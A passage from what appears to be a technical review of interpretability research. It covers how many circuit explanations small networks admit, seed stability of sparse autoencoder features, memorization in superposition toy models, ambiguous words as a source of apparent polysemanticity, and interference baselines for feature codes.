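Extra neurons can make it harder to tell which circuit a network uses, even when they separate features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check very large numbers of candidate explanations. One network computed the XOR of two inputs and had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

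The researchers ran every possible subnetwork as if it were the whole network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to describe every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 45,543 descriptions in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. A placement counted as a match only if changing a value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always produced the same output. Both algorithms had matches, with 159 different placements between them.

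The researchers then trained networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the width grew, the median number of descriptions found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit description, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

Some of the 85 circuits may be near-duplicates, because the search counts two circuits as different even if they differ by only one unimportant connection. The second search is harder to dismiss, since two different algorithms passed the intervention test. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

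Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This suggests that spare neurons are part of the reason a network computing few gates can have many explanations, and that each added gate rules some of them out.

The researchers tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. They caution that their networks differ greatly from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

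The necessity test in Gao and colleagues' work addresses part of this problem. If a network had two circuits that shared no nodes and could each do the task alone, removing one would barely affect performance. Removing the circuit severely hurt performance, so a complete, independent backup is unlikely. There could still be alternative circuits that share some of its nodes.

### What carries over to a second copy

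If chance decides which features share a neuron, a statement such as "neuron 17 responds to dogs and airplanes" describes only one training run. Comparisons between runs should use quantities that don't depend on how the neurons are numbered or rotated, such as WᵀW or the subspace that a group of features occupies.

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar issue because some of the directions they find change with the training seed. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of one autoencoder's directions had a close counterpart in a second autoencoder trained from another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions carried little of the useful signal and tended to lie in subspaces that did recur. In such cases, the subspace may be a better unit of analysis than the individual direction.

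A stricter test of a circuit is whether it predicts behavior that wasn't used to find it. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that controls whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If this description is right, a long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

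Another prediction was that an unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment would raise the average. With such a comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets. We learn more about the algorithm from these results than we would from a map of its neurons, and the first result also held in models with quite different weights.

### When the feature count is wrong

Any comparison between neurons and features assumes that the right things were counted. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) showed how this assumption can fail even in a toy model whose features are known. They used the toy autoencoder with 10,000 features, of which about ten were active in each example, and scaled every example to length 1. They trained it on a fixed set of T examples, whereas earlier work had generated new data throughout training.

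With two dimensions and a small training set, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The model was storing the examples instead of the features. With a large training set, it stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. At intermediate sizes, neither description fit well, and the loss on new data rose before it fell as the training set grew.

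In the original experiments, models began to learn features at about 5,000 examples. Adam Jermyn replicated the main result, but his models began to learn them at about 20,000. The two teams could not explain the difference. In further runs with two dimensions, Jermyn found that models learned features once each feature appeared roughly ten times in the training set, whatever the sparsity.

A model can also store a mixture of examples and features. Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and the model stored it alongside four features instead of the usual five. When Jermyn repeated more than five examples, the model stored five of them and no features.

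A feature count can suggest a shortage of dimensions that does not exist. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and only 50 training examples, which draw on 10,000 features. There are 100 features per dimension, but if the layer stores the examples instead, it has two dimensions for each one. To check this, Henighan and colleagues apply the capacity formula to the activations of the training examples as well as to the feature directions. When T examples form the corners of a polygon, each has 2/T of a dimension.

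The count can also be wrong without memorization. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is northwest of Denver. With 1,000 cities in the data, one could count 1,000 features. But the embeddings contained each city's two map coordinates, which a linear probe recovered for unseen cities with an R² of 0.98.

Keeping only the coordinates and removing the other dimensions, over 90% of the total, reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates instead reduced it to 22%. For this task, two features that vary continuously describe the layer better than 1,000 overlapping ones, so the layer has plenty of room even though counting 1,000 features makes it look crowded.

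A sparse autoencoder can't be relied on to find the right number of features, because the number of directions it finds depends partly on how many it is allowed. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data generated from two features. Over a wide range of settings, a randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 directions scored better on the training objective than the best one with two directions.

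### Words with two meanings

Measures of polysemanticity may also count neurons that only detect an ambiguous word. For example, a neuron that fires for both "river bank" and "savings bank" may be detecting the word "bank" rather than combining two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this explanation with 407 ambiguous words in nine language models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

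In every model, two sentences that shared a word but not its meaning produced more similar neuron activations than two sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

This is another reason neurons can look polysemantic even when the network has room to spare, but it probably doesn't explain most of the neurons that do. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer changed category, and 10.4% on average over all layers. They consider these figures conservative because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The correction requires text in which people have labeled the meaning of each word, so it is not yet practical for general use.

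Ait Hou and Hwa also report that 18% to 36% of active sparse autoencoder features respond about equally to two meanings of the same word. For GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many features gave nearly the same share.

Some of these features may not detect words. One fired for 232 different ambiguous words and on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say it encodes word form, but a feature that responds to so many words can't be identifying any particular one. A feature that tracked something unrelated to meaning would pass the same test.

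### Small overlaps and random directions

Measures of overlap also need a baseline. If features outnumber dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Borobia and colleagues found that random codes come very close to the minimum possible interference, so a layer near that minimum isn't necessarily well organized.

Their explanation uses a quantity called leverage. For the pseudoinverse readout, a feature's leverage is the fraction of its own value that the readout returns. If F features span d dimensions, the leverages h_i add up to d. After rescaling each readout to return its feature at full strength, the average squared interference divided by the minimum is

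d/(F(F − d)) × (Σ 1/h_i − F)

With four features in two dimensions, the ratio is 1 if every leverage is 0.5. If two features have leverages of 0.9 and the other two have 0.1, it is about 4.6. The ratio measures only how evenly leverage is spread across the features. Random directions spread it almost evenly, so they get close to the minimum ratio without any training.

Borobia and colleagues then examined 40 released decoder matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders. All had more interference than random codes of the same shape, with ratios from 1.006 to 1.20. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a language model with random weights, the ratios fell to between 1.004 and 1.007 in all ten layers they compared. The extra interference therefore seems to come from what the language model learned, not from fitting an autoencoder, so learned structure, if anything, moves a code away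 from minimum interference.

The ratio has no meaning in a layer with a dimension for every feature, because the minimum interference is then zero. It is more useful there to compare the features' overlaps with those of random directions, which are typically about 0.03 in a layer with 1,000 neurons. A single overlap of −1 would be very different from many overlaps of that size, even though it could have the same effect on an average over thousands of pairs.

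### Trained networks outside toy tasks

There is very little evidence about how often scarcity, rotation and training noise each cause polysemantic neurons in ordinary trained networks, and Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each contributes. The experiments that come closest to separating these causes use networks with known features, and most of those features are random numbers.

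The weight-sparse models are a step closer, since they are trained on code and researchers can inspect their circuits directly. But Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Many of their neurons stop responding during training, so a neuron count includes some that do nothing.

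*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights in models trained on code and simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging for circuit searches in networks built to be sparse, but gives little reason to expect the same of an ordinary network just because it has many neurons.

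Shi and colleagues describe Yıldırım's study of a transformer that predicts time series rather than text. Expanding one layer's activations into a larger set of sparse features changed performance by only 0.214% on average, and many of those features stayed inactive. Yıldırım concluded that the model did not need superposition to forecast well. The study covers one layer of one model, so it can't show how common this is.

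The tests in the table of causes would take a lot of compute to run on a large model. Widening the model or changing its seed means training it again several times, and raising the co-activation of two features means changing the data. Inspecting WᵀW takes less compute, but it requires already knowing which features to look for.
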